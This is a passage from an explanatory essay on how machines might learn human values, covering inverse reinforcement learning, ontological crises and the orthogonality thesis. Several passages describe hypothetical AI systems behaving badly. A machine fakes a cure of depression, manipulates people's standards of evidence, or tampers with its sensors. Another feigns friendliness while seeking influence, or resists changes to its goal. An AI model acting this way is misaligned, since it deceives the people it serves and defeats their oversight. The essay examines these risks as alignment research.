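Theorems like Savage's seem to contradict this, because they derive unique beliefs and desires from choices. But they assume that we know what Karl would choose from any menu of options. According to Elliott, we could know only how Karl would behave if his evidence were different, which is much less information. To find out which of two mediocre options he prefers, we would have to convince him that all the better ones were unavailable, and whatever convinced him would change his other beliefs too.

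Lewis's remedy was charity. Among the interpretations that fit, we should prefer the one that gives Karl attitudes reasonable for someone who had lived his life. People surely do interpret each other this way, but Lewis said little about what counts as reasonable or why reasonableness would be enough to decide between interpretations.

### Inverse reinforcement learning and the closed café

Engineers face the same problem when they try to teach a machine what people want. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes someone's behaviour and looks for the reward function that would best explain it.

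A designer can have a machine learn a person's goal instead of copying the person's behaviour. The machine can then pursue that goal in new surroundings, and can do better than the person at achieving it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe how such methods usually connect rewards to behaviour. Early ones looked for a reward function under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by as much as possible. Most later ones assume that people are noisily rational, so that they choose better options more often but not always:

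$$P(a)=\frac{e^{V(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{V(a')}}$$

Here $V(a)$ is the reward the person can expect from doing $a$. If $V$ is higher by 1 for one of two options, the person chooses that option about 73% of the time.

Suppose a café closed last week, and ten of its regulars, who haven't heard, go out for coffee. Nine walk to the closed café and one goes to the open café next door. If a learner has the closure in its data and treats the regulars as aware of it, the formula fits best when they value the closed café more than the open one by ln 9, or about 2.2. The learner therefore infers that they prefer closed cafés. An assistant that had learned this would direct people to other businesses that had shut.

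Noise can explain an occasional mistake, but not one that nearly everyone makes for the same reason. More observations of the same kind would only make the learner more confident in its mistaken inference.

The obvious fix is to let the learner be uncertain about what people believe. Suppose it initially assigns a 99% probability to Ruth wanting coffee and 1% to her liking closed cafés. It also assigns a 50% probability to her having heard that the café is closed. If she wants coffee, she will go only if she thinks the café is open, and if she likes closed cafés, she will go only if she knows it is closed. When Ruth sets off for the café, the learner's probability that she likes closed cafés stays at 1%, while its probability that she hasn't heard rises from 50% to 99%. If the learner had been certain that she had heard, its probability that she likes closed cafés would have risen from 1%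 to 100%.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that could use short sequences of actions, such as choosing where to eat, to jointly infer a person's preferences, false beliefs and inconsistency over time. They modelled the person as a small program that plans and acts, and had the learner infer the program's settings.

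Inconsistency matters because people give in to nearby temptations. Someone who would prefer a salad may buy a doughnut when the doughnut shop is on the way. Evans and colleagues modelled naive agents, which don't foresee this, and sophisticated agents, which plan around it. Either kind may visit one restaurant more often while getting more out of another, so a learner that only counted visits would infer the wrong preference.

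The method can account for a false belief or a weakness for nearby doughnuts only because its designers gave the program a setting for each. If people make a mistake that the program has no setting for, the learner will again attribute it to a preference. The designer also supplied the 99% in the café example, because the learner could not have inferred it from one walk to a closed café.

### Planners and rewards

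The exchange of probability for utility assumes that people choose rationally given what they believe. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption and divide a person into a reward function, which covers everything the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's reasoning, false beliefs and biases. Together these produce a policy, which is what the person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose the learner already knows the whole policy, so more observation can't help.

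Any policy is consistent with any reward function, because there is always a planner that maps one to the other. For example, a planner could ignore the reward function and produce the same policy regardless.

Suppose Ruth takes her umbrella exactly when the barometer is low. Several explanations fit this behaviour equally well. She might hate getting wet and plan sensibly, or love getting wet and plan so badly that she always does the opposite of what would suit her. She might also want nothing and follow a fixed routine, or want only to do, at each moment, precisely what she does.

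A machine that acted on the wrong reward function could do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the machine does, its loss under some reward function it can't rule out is at least half the worst possible loss.

The paper's main result is that preferring simpler theories, as scientists usually do when many theories fit their data, doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a thing's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward that fit Ruth must together generate her policy, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. The absurd pairs come close to that minimum, because a programmer could write each of them by adding a line or two to the policy. One such pair combines a planner that follows the policy whatever the reward is with a reward that is always zero.

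The sensible account of Ruth is probably longer, because it has to record how far she falls short of rationality in each situation, and human biases are irregular. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for things, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about which behaviour is irrational, which suggests that the sensible account contains information that isn't in the policy.

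Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this last step is a conjecture. The shortest program for Ruth's policy might give her roughly the wants and reasoning she really has, in which case the sensible account would be about as short as the absurd ones. But its length still wouldn't distinguish it from the reversed account, in which Ruth wants the opposite and plans perversely, because reversing both parts takes only a few extra symbols. This part of the result holds however complicated people are, provided the choice of programming language is reasonable.

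Armstrong and Mindermann say the learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They compare this need to Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is a little loose, because what a person wants is a fact about that person. More usefully, they observe that people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree. People can't have reached this agreement through observation and a preference for simple explanations alone, so they must share some assumptions, which a designer could try to identify.

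### Asking, telling and looking inside

A learner can interact with the person whose values it is trying to infer, as well as observe them. In an assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell introduced in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a machine share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. This gives the person a reason to teach the machine and the machine a reason to learn about the reward function before it acts.

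Suppose an assistant sees Ruth heading for a closed café. It is 70% sure that she wants coffee, in which case taking her to the café next door would have a value of 5. Otherwise she is meeting a friend on the doorstep, and taking her elsewhere would have a value of −10. Redirecting her without asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 10, or 0.5. Asking first would interrupt her, which has a value of −0.5, but the assistant could then redirect her only if she wants coffee. The expected value of asking is 0.7 × 5 − 0.5, or 3, so the assistant asks.

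It could also tell her that the café has closed and see where she goes. That changes her belief but not what she wants, so it is a much better test than watching her for another week.

But to interpret her reply, the assistant still needs a model of how her wants and beliefs lead her to speak and act. Asking is worthwhile only because the assistant's model gives some weight to the friend on the doorstep. If it gave none, the assistant would redirect Ruth with complete confidence. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Milli and colleagues showing that a badly specified model of what people want can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

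Language makes some of this far easier, since we can distinguish Ruth from Tom by asking how likely they think rain is. LaCroix goes further in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, arguing that a machine can't be robustly aligned with human values without linguistic communication. Even if he is right, communication might not be enough. Speech is also behaviour, so the result about planners applies to it too, and a perverse planner would produce lies to match. The learner has to assume that people are mostly sincere and know their own minds. Sincerity is usually a fair assumption when the subject is as ordinary as rain. Self-knowledge is less certain, because even the order of the questions can change what people report about their own values.

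Another reply is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns behaviour, and two people who behave identically may have quite different mental processes. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala defines human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function, its estimates of future reward. On that definition, a learner could in principle find a person's values by studying their brain.

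If Ruth's brain held a quantity that rose when the barometer fell and led her to bring in the washing and cancel a picnic, we would have good reason to call it her belief about rain. We could then check whether it was nearer to 0.3 or 0.46. However, an estimate of future reward, like the one that kept the model-free agent going through the left-hand door, combines prediction and preference. If Ruth's brain stored only the combined badness of leaving the umbrella at home, there would be no separate probability, and no fact about whether she was more like Tom.

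### Working out one value from another

Even if a learner somehow got Ruth's beliefs right, it would have seen her deal with only a tiny share of the things she cares about. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the value generalisation problem. For example, he would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had the chance to show it by running away from one.

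Statistics can fill some of these gaps. For example, Spotify predicts whether someone will like an unfamiliar band from what similar listeners enjoy. That won't work for a disaster or a technology that nobody has encountered, and more capable machines have to get more of these cases right.

People can infer each other's values without the statistics. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because the cousin presumably wants to stay healthy and believes that scorpions sting. On this view, most of our values are instrumental, so a learner can infer some values from others.

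His formula for the value of an outcome *o* adds whatever it is worth in itself, $r(o)$, to the difference it makes to other outcomes:

$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_i \text{Impact}(o,x_i)$$

The impact on each $x_i$ is the expected value with *o* minus the expected value without it, using the person's own probabilities. For example, suppose Miriam gets a flu vaccine. She assigns catching flu a value of −10 and thinks the vaccine cuts her chance of catching it from 20% to 5%. Her expected value is −2 without the vaccine and −0.5 with it, so the impact is 1.5. If she also assigns the unpleasantness of the injection a value of −0.5, the total impact is 1.

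An inverse reinforcement learner that saw Miriam get vaccinated at the clinic might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It would then have no reason to expect her to avoid a colleague with a cough, and it might book her a vaccination against a disease that no longer exists. De Font-Reaulx attributes this mistake to the usual practice of representing values with a utility function, which shows how much Miriam values each thing but not why. A learner that represented her reasons could infer that she wants the vaccine from her desire to avoid the flu, or infer that desire from her decision to get vaccinated.

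This improves on treating each value as a separate fact, and de Font-Reaulx had already proposed it at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023. It doesn't solve the problem of unknown beliefs, though, because every inference from one value to another depends on a belief. He gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. If we already know he hates anchovies, we can tell he has made a mistake. If we don't, and we guess wrong, reasoning from that value to others will also mislead us about which pizza toppings and birthday presents he would like.

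The argument also depends on people's values being connected in this way. The evidence for this is mixed, although De Font-Reaulx says that neuroscience overwhelmingly supports it. The overtrained rats that kept pressing for unwanted food, for instance, were not acting on its current value to them. A learner also can't use the formula to work out $r(o)$, the part of a value that doesn't derive from anything else. It can deduce that Macron's cousin dislikes scorpions, but not whether the angler's brother would care about a newly discovered animal that feels pain.

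De Font-Reaulx ends with a problem that arises even when the learner gets everything right. Suppose a man values smoking because he wrongly believes that it will hardly affect his health, and he would stop if he knew better. The problem is whether a machine that serves him should bring him cigarettes. A learner that had recorded only how much he likes to smoke could not detect this problem, because it would have no record that the facts about lung cancer mattered to him.

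## Values stated in concepts that may be replaced

A learner that overcame these difficulties and worked out exactly what the angler believes and wants would have his values stated in his own concepts, such as fish, pain and cruelty. The learner may divide up the world differently, and the angler may one day give up some of these concepts. On the constitutive reading, his values have no content without those concepts.

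According to *Values*, an overview of research on agents, an agent has to state its values in terms of its world model, which leaves out most of the world and changes as the agent learns. Some changes may leave no sensible way to update the values, which researchers call an ontological crisis.

### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth imagines a machine that tries to find out what he wants by showing him pictures of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. In one world, there is a genocide in a remote country. He would hate that, but the pictures don't show it, so he ranks this world level with the others. In a few other worlds, he notices mass graves in a news broadcast and ranks those worlds low. The machine may conclude that he wants genocides kept out of the news.

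The machine has learned how good the worlds look to him, but he cares about how good they are. Wentworth argues that this gap is hard to close because most of what people value consists of latent variables, which a model infers but never directly observes. For example, we infer from a smile that someone is happy, but we care whether they really are. We can also care about the happiness of people we will never meet.

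A machine can act on such a value only if something in its own model corresponds to the person's latent variable. The pointers problem is to work out what in the world, or in another agent's model, corresponds to that variable, and what "corresponds" means. Trees are a fairly easy case because they form a repeated pattern. Examining one tells you about others, so even an alien would have a reason to notice them. Ghosts are harder because an accurate model contains none, yet someone may want ghosts to be happy, and not merely want to believe that they are.

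If the machine uses the person's world model, it will make the person's mistakes, but if it uses its own, some of the person's values may be undefined.

Sharing a concept with the machine would not be enough either. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, imagined talking with an alien until you both mean the same thing by "happiness". The alien may still not care whether anyone is happy. Ngo considered this a separate problem from sharing concepts, but Wentworth replied that the two are related. Even if a machine has the right concept, its designers need to identify that concept before they can train the machine to act on it.

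### Learning that there are no ghosts

In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Abram Demski accepts that, in the simplest case, someone who cares about ghosts can learn that there are none and have less to worry about. He therefore imagines a more complex case, in which someone tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors in everything they do, and justifies honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives as ways of pleasing them.

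Even this need not cause a crisis if the person's beliefs already settle how they would live without ghosts, since a machine could learn that too. The hard case is a person who would not know what to do and would not trust their own first reaction. Demski describes three ways they might respond:

- They could drop the explanations and keep the values, and so go on being honest and sparing their relatives.
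- They could drop every value they had explained by ghosts, which would leave things like physical pleasure, beauty and dancing.
- They could try to keep whatever they would have come to value anyway, and drop whatever the belief in ghosts had distorted.

The last response seems the most sensible, but it depends on what the person would have valued if they had never believed in ghosts, which they have no way to check. Demski thinks the person needs philosophical help, and that a machine should not treat their first reaction as revealing their true values.

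One critic objected that few people's values work like this. Someone who learns that ghosts don't exist will keep protecting their family, because their concern for their family hardly depends on ghosts. Maio and Olson's experiment supports this objection. If people have seldom thought about why they value honesty, they can probably stop believing an official reason for it without valuing honesty much less.

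Demski's more realistic example is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Suppose a machine models all these problems in detail and has no concept of depression, while the people it serves can't follow its model. It could satisfy them by convincing them that depression had been cured, which would be a disaster. It could also adopt their cruder model, but then it wouldn't use its better understanding.

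Demski suggests considering the patients' point of view. You might trust a psychiatrist who had won a Nobel prize for a new theory of depression to judge how depressed someone is better than you can. Similarly, people who don't understand a machine's model could come to believe that its estimates track depression. Demski therefore proposes that machines pursue people's values using models that, by people's own standards, track what they care about.

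This proposal is more promising than looking for one correct translation, but it requires the machine to learn people's standards of evidence as well as their values. Demski gives the example of a machine that thinks the moon is made of blue cheese. Even if its values were exactly right, people who doubted its view of the moon shouldn't trust its plans. A persuasive machine could also cheat easily by trying to change what people accept as good evidence.

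### De Blanc's translation method

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, tried to find a mechanical way to translate an agent's goals from one ontology to another. He considers a machine that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If its designers replace its classical physics with quantum physics, its ontology may no longer contain atoms, in which case its goal will refer to nothing.

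The designers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which the machine will have no matter what physics it believes. De Blanc rejects this option because designers want a machine to change the world, and a machine that cares only about readings may tamper with whatever produces them.

His method applies to finite state models, which have finitely many hidden states. When the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The agent then gets a sensor reading, with probabilities that depend on the new state. Let $T^x$ be the table of transition probabilities for action $x$, and $A$ the table of reading probabilities. A subscript 0 marks the old model and a subscript 1 the new one.

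The aim is to find a translation $\phi$ that gives, for each new state, a probability distribution over the old states. The utility of a new state is then an average of the old utilities:

$$U_1(s)=\sum_t \phi(t\mid s)\,U_0(t)$$

De Blanc requires $\phi$ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have nearly the same structure, $\phi$ should also come close to matching their states one to one. To find $\phi$, he adds a second translation, written $\psi$ here, from old states to new ones. He then looks for the pair that makes each model the best possible substitute for the other.

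For example, to predict what an action will do in the new model, the agent can translate its current state into the old model, apply the old transition probabilities and translate the result back. This should come as close as possible to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and translated states should lead to the right sensor readings. De Blanc measures the mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

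$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

This is zero when $q$ matches $p$, and large when $q$ gives a low probability to something that $p$ makes likely. For a whole table, we add up the divergences of its columns, one for each state. The best pair of translations minimises the total:

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\|\psi T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\|A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\|\phi T_1^x\psi)+D(A_0\|A_1\psi)$$

De Blanc tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. His program started from random translations and improved them in small steps. The best of ten runs matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and split the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old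 inner cells. The right-hand end kept its utility of 1 and every other cell got 0, as we would hope.

The method also gives a reasonable answer for a less obvious goal. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells, the translated utilities would be about 0.5 for the third of the five cells and 1 for the fourth. The agent would therefore stand in the fourth, which is still one step from the right-hand end.

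### When two states become four

The corridor is an easy case because its ends are easy to recognise in both models. The angler's discovery that pain in fish is really two processes is a harder case.

Suppose a machine looks after a tank of fish. In its old model, a fish is either in pain, which has a utility of 0, or calm, which has a utility of 1. A fish in either state is restless half the time. The other half, a fish in pain thrashes and a calm fish keeps still. The machine's only action is to wait, which leaves each fish's state unchanged.

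The machine then adopts a better model, in which one process registers damage and another resembles fear. A fish with both always thrashes, a fish with just one is always restless, and a fish with neither is always still. Waiting again changes nothing. Two translations now tie for the best score:

| New state | Behaviour | Utility if damage counts as pain | Utility if fear counts as pain |
|---|---|---|---|
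| Damage and fear | Thrashes | 0 | 0 |
| Damage only | Restless | 0 | 1 |
| Fear only | Restless | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | Still | 1 | 1 |

In the translation where damage counts as pain, translating "pain" back gives "damage and fear" and "damage only" a probability of 1/2 each. A fish with both damage and fear stays that way in the new model. If we translate its state into the old model and back, we predict this with a probability of only 1/2, which adds a penalty of ln 2, or about 0.69. The other three new states each add the same penalty. The old model also predicts each new state's sensor reading with a probability of only 1/2, which adds another four times ln 2. The two terms in the opposite direction are zero, so the total penalty is about 5.55.

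The translation in which fear counts as pain has the same total. Splitting both middle states evenly between pain and calm would be a natural compromise, but its total is about 7.5 at best, so the method excludes it.

If the machine can buy either a drug that blocks damage signals or one that removes fear, the two translations will lead it to buy different drugs. It could average the utilities from the two translations, which would make the drugs equally good, but the old utility function gives it no reason to do that either.

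A small change in the facts would break the tie. If fear faded over time while damage lasted, the method would count damage as pain, because pain lasted in the old model. But how long each state lasts seems a poor way to decide which one matters. De Blanc's method preserves a state's role in the agent's predictions, which may not be what made the state good or bad.

De Blanc called the method ad hoc and noted that it would take too much computation for large ontologies. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) takes his main lesson to be that small changes of ontology should produce nearly equivalent utility functions, and adds that much remains unknown about which changes leave a model's answers the same. The fish example shows that adding even one distinction can leave a goal without a definite meaning.

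### Finding or extending a concept

Another approach, which researchers call ontology identification, is to look for the old concept inside the new model. The usual example is a machine whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible, where its designers define diamond as carbon atoms bonded in a certain pattern. If the machine learns that atoms have nuclei made of smaller particles, it has to recognise carbon as the atoms with six protons. It also has to decide whether those with extra neutrons count, which the designers may never have considered.

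*The Pointer Resolution Problem* discusses a version of this approach for trained networks. Researchers would find the network's internal representation of, say, what its user intends, find the process it uses to search for plans, and redirect the search toward that representation. This would require tools that reliably identify such concepts inside a network, and a dangerous system might not have a single search process to redirect.

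Stuart Armstrong's proposal, concept extrapolation, starts from cases in which it becomes unclear how a concept applies. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he says that a car in a slightly different colour can sensibly be classified only as a car. But when an agent's ontology changes drastically, it can be very unclear how to extend its concepts. A machine that noticed this could keep several versions of a concept, and act cautiously or ask someone when those versions gave different results. In the fish tank example, it would ask about restless fish before buying a drug.

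Armstrong sees extending values to new situations as central to making AI safe, because he expects capabilities to extend more easily than values do. Asking for guidance helps only if someone has a good answer. He thinks people handle these cases quite well in ordinary life, but doubts that their methods would still work for a superintelligence.

### Whether machines share human concepts

All these proposals would be easier to carry out if different minds tended to form the same concepts. Wentworth expects this to happen often, because the world contains patterns, which he calls natural abstractions, that are useful to anyone trying to predict it. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he writes that if he were wrong in an extreme way, a faithful translation of a human concept might be too long to fit inside the machine, and nobody could then hope to give it the full range of human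 values.

Experiments provide some support for shared concepts. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues tested whether different networks represent the same pairs of items as similar. These similarity patterns matched more closely among more capable vision models, and more capable language models matched vision models more closely. However, the match between language and vision models reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the researchers left open whether this was a lot or a little.

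Text models represent a passage as a long list of numbers, and different models produce different lists for the same passage. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a program can learn to convert one model's lists into another's without seeing any passage in both forms. This would hardly be possible unless the models organised meanings in similar ways.

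But the language models in these experiments all learned from human writing, which may be why they agree with one another. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) compared language models with classic data on how people categorise things. The models formed categories broadly similar to people's, but did much worse at matching people's sense of which members are typical, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. This matters for values because difficult moral cases are often untypical. For example, two agents could agree about nearly every case of pain and still disagree about whether a restless fish is in pain.

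Studies of everyday objects also provide little evidence about concepts such as happiness, which may depend more on having a human mind. Even if a machine's concept matched the human one perfectly, that would not show that the machine cares about what the concept describes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose views Wentworth was contrasting with his own, suspects that much of their disagreement is about this. He doubts that current training methods can reliably give a machine whatever goal its designers choose, even if there is a fairly short translation between its concepts and ours.

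### Which values survive

Ngo's *Science-informed normativity* (2022) asks what happens to people's values as their ontologies improve. An egoist who cares only about his own pleasure and a utilitarian who cares about everyone's might both accept Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree. The utilitarian could then keep much the same values, but the egoist would no longer have a single future self to care about. Ngo thinks a reasonable egoist would start to care somewhat about people who are partly him, and so move closer to the utilitarian.

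An improvement can also lead people to disagree. Ngo imagines two people who start with almost the same value, refusing to coerce others, and who both come to think of themselves as made up of parts that want different things. One still objects only to coercing other people. The other decides that using guilt to force herself to work is also coercion.

These examples depend on what counts as a *reasonable* way to restate a value. Someone could always act as if the old ontology were true, and Ngo needs a reason to rule this out. He suggests that our standards of reasonableness will also change as we learn more, and that if they converge, we can use the standards they converge on. If they diverge, he accepts that there may be no right answer. His suggestion doesn't help anyone who has to restate a value now.

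Ngo has also questioned whether many human values would survive a much better ontology. Someone who disapproves of betting may have trouble explaining the objection after realising that every decision under uncertainty is a kind of bet. He worries that even happiness might make little sense once we fully understand minds. A critic replied that happiness is a useful part of our best descriptions of people, and that a machine which dropped it for a more detailed theory would have failed to represent what people want. A chemist who knows about molecules can still want a glass of water, and the critic seems right about happiness too, as long as the concept still distinguishes real cases.

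Thane Ruthenis, another alignment researcher, argues that real values are robust to these changes. People didn't stop caring about each other when they learned that they were made of atoms. He compares someone who loses faith in God to a child who comes home to find that his mother hasn't baked the cake she promised. The child is disappointed, but his values are the same. Ruthenis suggests that we might define values as whatever survives a change of ontology. This would make his claim true by definition, and a religious person's deepest commitments wouldn't count as values if she lost them with her faith.

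### When a translated goal becomes an end in itself

A better ontology may also give an agent new things to value. Ngo's *Value systematization* describes an agent coming to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. His clearest example is utilitarianism, which replaces many moral intuitions with a single concern for welfare. The agent trades off simplicity against what Ngo calls conservatism, which means preserving its existing values.

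Ngo worries that machines will do the same with worse results. A machine that values emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might come to see both as examples of gaining influence over them. If it came to care about influence instead, it could stay friendly only as long as that was useful. However, Ngo thinks early advanced systems may be more conservative than people because they have more room to store complicated values. He also describes the opposite process, in which an agent that wanted resources in general comes to want only money because money was the only resource in its training.

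Ruthenis objects that working with a broader concept doesn't require caring about it. Suppose an agent cares only about Alice and Bob, and learns how the economy affects their lives. It may then try to improve the whole economy, but only for their sake. The agent gains a new instrumental value when it translates its goal into economic terms, but its terminal value doesn't change.

Ngo agrees that this can happen, and that the question is why people's translated goals so often become ends in themselves. He thinks they do mainly because people have incomplete ontologies and want values that give clear answers in new situations. Ruthenis thinks they do because human brains never stop learning what to value, so a means can become an end. If Ruthenis is right, a machine that stopped learning values when its training ended might not systematise them at all.

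Neither offers experimental evidence, but we could tell the outcomes apart by presenting the agent with a policy that would help the economy but harm Alice and Bob. An agent that still values the economy only for their sake will reject it, while one that now cares about everyone may accept it. This is the same kind of test as looking at how the angler treats dogs.

### Whether translation preserves a value

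Ngo and Ruthenis also disagreed about when a value has changed. Suppose someone wants a particular gear in a machine to keep turning, and later realises they would be just as happy with a replacement that drove the same piston. Ngo describes this as moving from valuing the gear itself to valuing what it does, while Ruthenis says the person has merely discovered what they valued all along.

We can sometimes settle this by looking at how the person behaved before the change. Suppose the angler has always been happy to have surgery under anaesthetic, knowing that it would damage his body, but dreaded being frightened. This suggests that he minded suffering, not damage as such. When he learns that pain in fish is two processes, he has a reason to count the one that resembles fear, and a machine that did so on his behalf would probably be preserving his value.

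But his earlier attitudes may not settle the matter. He may have minded damage and fear only when they came together, and never thought about either alone. In that case, both translations fit everything he used to value, and choosing between them adds something new to his values. His approval afterwards would not show that he had chosen correctly, because he might have approved of the other choice just as readily. Asking him beforehand has a problem too, since a devout believer, for example, may deny that any future self without faith carries on his values, however content that self turns out to be.

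This supports only a modest version of the constitutive reading. People and machines need concepts to state their values, and a change of concepts can leave those values unable to settle some cases. For this reason, Taylor and others treat ontological change as evidence against the orthogonality thesis. But the new concepts don't determine which values should replace the old ones. The machine in the fish tank ended up with a perfectly accurate model of its fish but still had no reason to buy one drug rather than the other.

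## Whether better beliefs would lead to better values

Some people think a sufficiently capable machine would work out what is good and act accordingly. If they are right, developers could improve a machine's values just by improving its beliefs.

### The convergence argument

Their argument has three premises:

1. There are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone happens to want.
2. A capable enough agent would discover them.
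3. Any agent that believed them would want to act on them, strongly enough to override its other goals.

If all three premises are true, capable agents will end up with the same values wherever moral truths determine which values are right. But someone who treated the premises as independent and gave each an 80% chance could be only about 51% confident in the conclusion. One defender of the argument, who is 85% sure that there are moral truths, still gives roughly even odds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently.

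This defender supports the first premise with a wager. If there are no moral truths, nothing matters, so we lose nothing by assuming that there are some. But many people who reject moral truths would say that some things still matter. Even if the wager works, it only gives us a reason to act as if there are moral truths, while a developer needs to know what a machine will do.

Values might also converge without any moral truths. A commenter on *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* gives the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 points each per round if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does, while a player who cheats a cooperator gets 5. The other player will cooperate until you cheat, and never again. If there is always a 90% chance of another round, you can expect 30 points from cooperating throughout and 14 from cheating. If the chance is only 20%, you can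 expect 3.75 from cooperating and 5.25 from cheating. Every player who wants points and expects a long game will therefore converge on cooperating, but only as an instrumental value, because the same players will cheat when they expect a short game.

The second premise is harder to assess. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future normally, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on Wednesday, even though he knows exactly how much the agony will hurt. Defenders of the convergence argument say that anyone who reasoned well enough would see that the day of the week makes no difference. They add that we can't observe truths about value, but we can't observe mathematical truths either, and a machine capable of taking over the world would surely know those.

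A critic points out that the man has no false beliefs and that his preferences are consistent. Parfit used the case to argue that consistency isn't enough to make someone rational. That doesn't show that greater intelligence would cure him. The critic compares possible sets of beliefs to a spider's web with many dense clusters, each coherent and defensible. Reasoning takes a thinker towards a nearby cluster, but the true one looks no different from the others.

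A defender of the view that better beliefs would lead to better values might reply that reasoning can reveal new truths as well as make old beliefs more coherent. That is plausible for mathematics, where a false assumption often leads to a contradiction. But a man who doesn't care about any pain he will feel on future Tuesdays could stay indifferent forever without contradicting himself, so skill at mathematics is weak evidence that a machine would discover moral truths.

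Humeans reject the third premise because they deny that a belief can motivate anyone without a desire. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky calls a version of this premise "universalist moral internalism". His counterexample is a paperclip maximiser, a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could predict perfectly what people would call good, but it would choose actions by considering only the purely factual question of how many paperclips would result.

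Someone might object that this machine doesn't *really* understand goodness. Yudkowsky answers that this makes no practical difference if the machine predicts people as well as anyone could and is just as good at making paperclips.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts that a machine might master moral philosophy to deceive people and never use it to question its own goal, but he doesn't think this is obvious. Clever people who care about nobody else seem to show that it can happen. Those who think better beliefs would lead to better values reply that even these people care about their own suffering, and that people often fail to do what they know they should. But a machine that cared only about its own suffering would hardly have discovered morality. Mice also avoid pain, so intelligence probably isn't why clever people mind it.

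### The orthogonality thesis

If the convergence argument is sound, the orthogonality thesis is false. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term, defined it as the thesis that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* says that people often confuse the claim about what is possible with a much bolder one, that intelligence and motivation have almost nothing to do with each other.

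| Version | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | For any goal that an agent could work out how to pursue, some possible agent pursues it | Proof that no highly intelligent agent could have some such goal |
| Strong | Such an agent need not be any more complicated or defective than its goal requires | Proof that some goals need extra machinery or limit an agent's intelligence |
| No correlation | Learning how intelligent an agent is tells us almost nothing about its goals | Evidence that intelligent agents tend to have certain goals |

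Bostrom's version is close to the weak form. The convergence argument would refute all three.

Yudkowsky supports the first two with a thought experiment. Suppose aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them, and we would remember to eat and do useful research along the way. A machine that wanted paperclips could reason the same way without the payment. The thesis excludes impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, because no payment would help us achieve them.

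The thesis also doesn't imply that every design can have every goal. It would be hard to give some designs any goal other than a certain pattern of sensor readings. Bostrom's "any level of intelligence" needs qualifying too, since a beetle can't want to prove a theorem. This is a limit on simple agents, and a highly capable agent can still have a simple goal. The limit therefore doesn't refute the whole thesis, though another commenter on *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* thinks it does, because some goals don't fit into a simple world model.

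*Emergent morality in AI weakens the Orthogonality Thesis* accepts that Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" makes a strong case that a machine's final goal could be amoral, but argues that the gap matters much less to how the machine pursues that goal. A paperclip maximiser might keep its promises while it needed trading partners, but like the players in the repeated game, it would do so only as long as it benefited.

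An agent also has a reason to protect its goal. In an example from Yudkowsky, Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses, because he doesn't want people to die and expects that the pill would lead him to kill some. In the same way, if a paperclip maximiser expected to make a billion paperclips with its present goal and a thousand after adopting a kinder one, it would keep its present goal.

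This argument applies only to changes that the agent foresees and can refuse. An agent's values might instead change as it learns, without giving it a chance to refuse. Some people also try to get rid of their own desires, as addicts do when they seek help.

### The obliqueness thesis

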